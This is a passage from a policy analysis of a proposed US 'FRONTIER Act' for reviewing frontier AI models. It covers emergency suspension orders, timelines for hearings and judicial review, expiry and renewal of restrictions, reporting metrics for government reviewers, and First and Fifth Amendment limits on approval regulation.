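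An emergency order would begin as a provisional order, based on the Secretary's preliminary view of the danger. He must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To continue, he must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew the final order any number of times, for 90 days each, if he makes a new finding each time.

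Suppose Alder receives a provisional order on 1 June. It has until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, which is better than making Alder prove that Heron is safe. But he or an official he picks would also decide whether his order stands.

Alder can't sue yet unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Any other lawsuit has to wait for a final order, which might come as late as 16 July. By then Heron will have lost 45 of the 49 days it would have led. If the Secretary lets the order lapse, there is no final order, and apparently no court ever decides whether the suspension was lawful. The government kept Fable offline for less than three weeks, and an order that short would get no ordinary court review.

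The Secretary must send the order to four congressional committees within three days. He must also publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so the public might learn less about a suspension that ends within 45 days than about a longer one.

The reported Senate draft would let a company challenge a block in federal court, but the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have. An appeal matters much more if it comes early, so a simple improvement to the FRONTIER Act would let a judge examine a provisional order within a week, perhaps in private, while the order stays in force.

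Expiry dates are meant to stop restrictions from continuing by default, because someone must act to renew them. Without an expiry date, a restriction continues until an official takes the risk of lifting it and being blamed if something goes wrong. Officials can still renew a restriction without reconsidering it, by changing the date on the last finding and signing it again. The FRONTIER Act forbids this in principle, because each renewal must rest on the facts at the time, but a busy court may not look closely at a fifth renewal.

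The FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for its verification system, so private evaluators whose income depended on it would have a strong reason to defend it. ARI's blueprint handles this better because it would end after nine years, although that is a long time in AI.

### Counting what reviews find

Nobody knows how many dangerous studies IRBs prevent, partly because nobody kept records from the start. AI reviewers could avoid this problem by reporting every six months how many models they examined, how long the reviews took, how often they found a listed danger, what the developers changed, and how many requests were unrelated to the listed dangers.

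Suppose the NSA examines 48 models in a year, finds a listed danger in three, and makes 400 recommendations, 310 of which concern something other than the listed dangers. The legislators who wrote the law would know at once that the review had gone beyond those dangers. If the NSA instead found listed dangers in 30 of the 48 models, the legislators would have good reason to pay for more reviewers.

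The FRONTIER Act requires several reports to Congress, but none would contain these figures. The Secretary would report twice a year on emergency orders, which are likely to be rare. Commerce would also send Congress and the president yearly totals of safety incidents, and the Government Accountability Office would study whether there were enough verification organisations and whether they were independent. The most useful material would be in the verifiers' assessments, which developers must publish with redactions. An outsider could compile some of the figures by reading them all.

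If Congress judges the NSA by how many dangers it finds, the agency's reviewers may start recording every small flaw as a serious cyber threat to raise the count. A second group could check for this by re-examining a random sample of the findings. This would be cheap, but the group would need security clearances.

The counts wouldn't prove that the review prevented anything. If the NSA missed its deadline for some models, Congress could compare the outcomes of releasing those models with the outcomes of releasing reviewed ones. Even that comparison would mislead if the NSA had examined the most dangerous models first, as it should.

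### Legal limits on approval regulation

Existing law would restrain reviewers even if Congress did not. President Trump's order disclaims any power to license models, and a president generally needs a statute to forbid a company to sell its product. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. An agency that read "cyberattack" to include political misinformation would therefore probably lose if a developer sued.

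The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away its property, though officials can act first in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's procedure seems to have been written with this in mind.

The First Amendment is the most uncertain limit. Courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed such a system only if the censor had to go to court and prove its case, the court ruled quickly, and any delay before the ruling was brief. Anthropic's draft would satisfy these conditions fairly easily, but a 45-day suspension that can't be challenged in an ordinary lawsuit would be much harder to defend.

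It isn't clear that these conditions apply to releasing a model. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring an export licence for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Courts may treat Heron's ability to break into a power station as conduct and its essays as speech. A review confined to hacking and weapons would then probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would probably fail one if it began to judge Heron's opinions.
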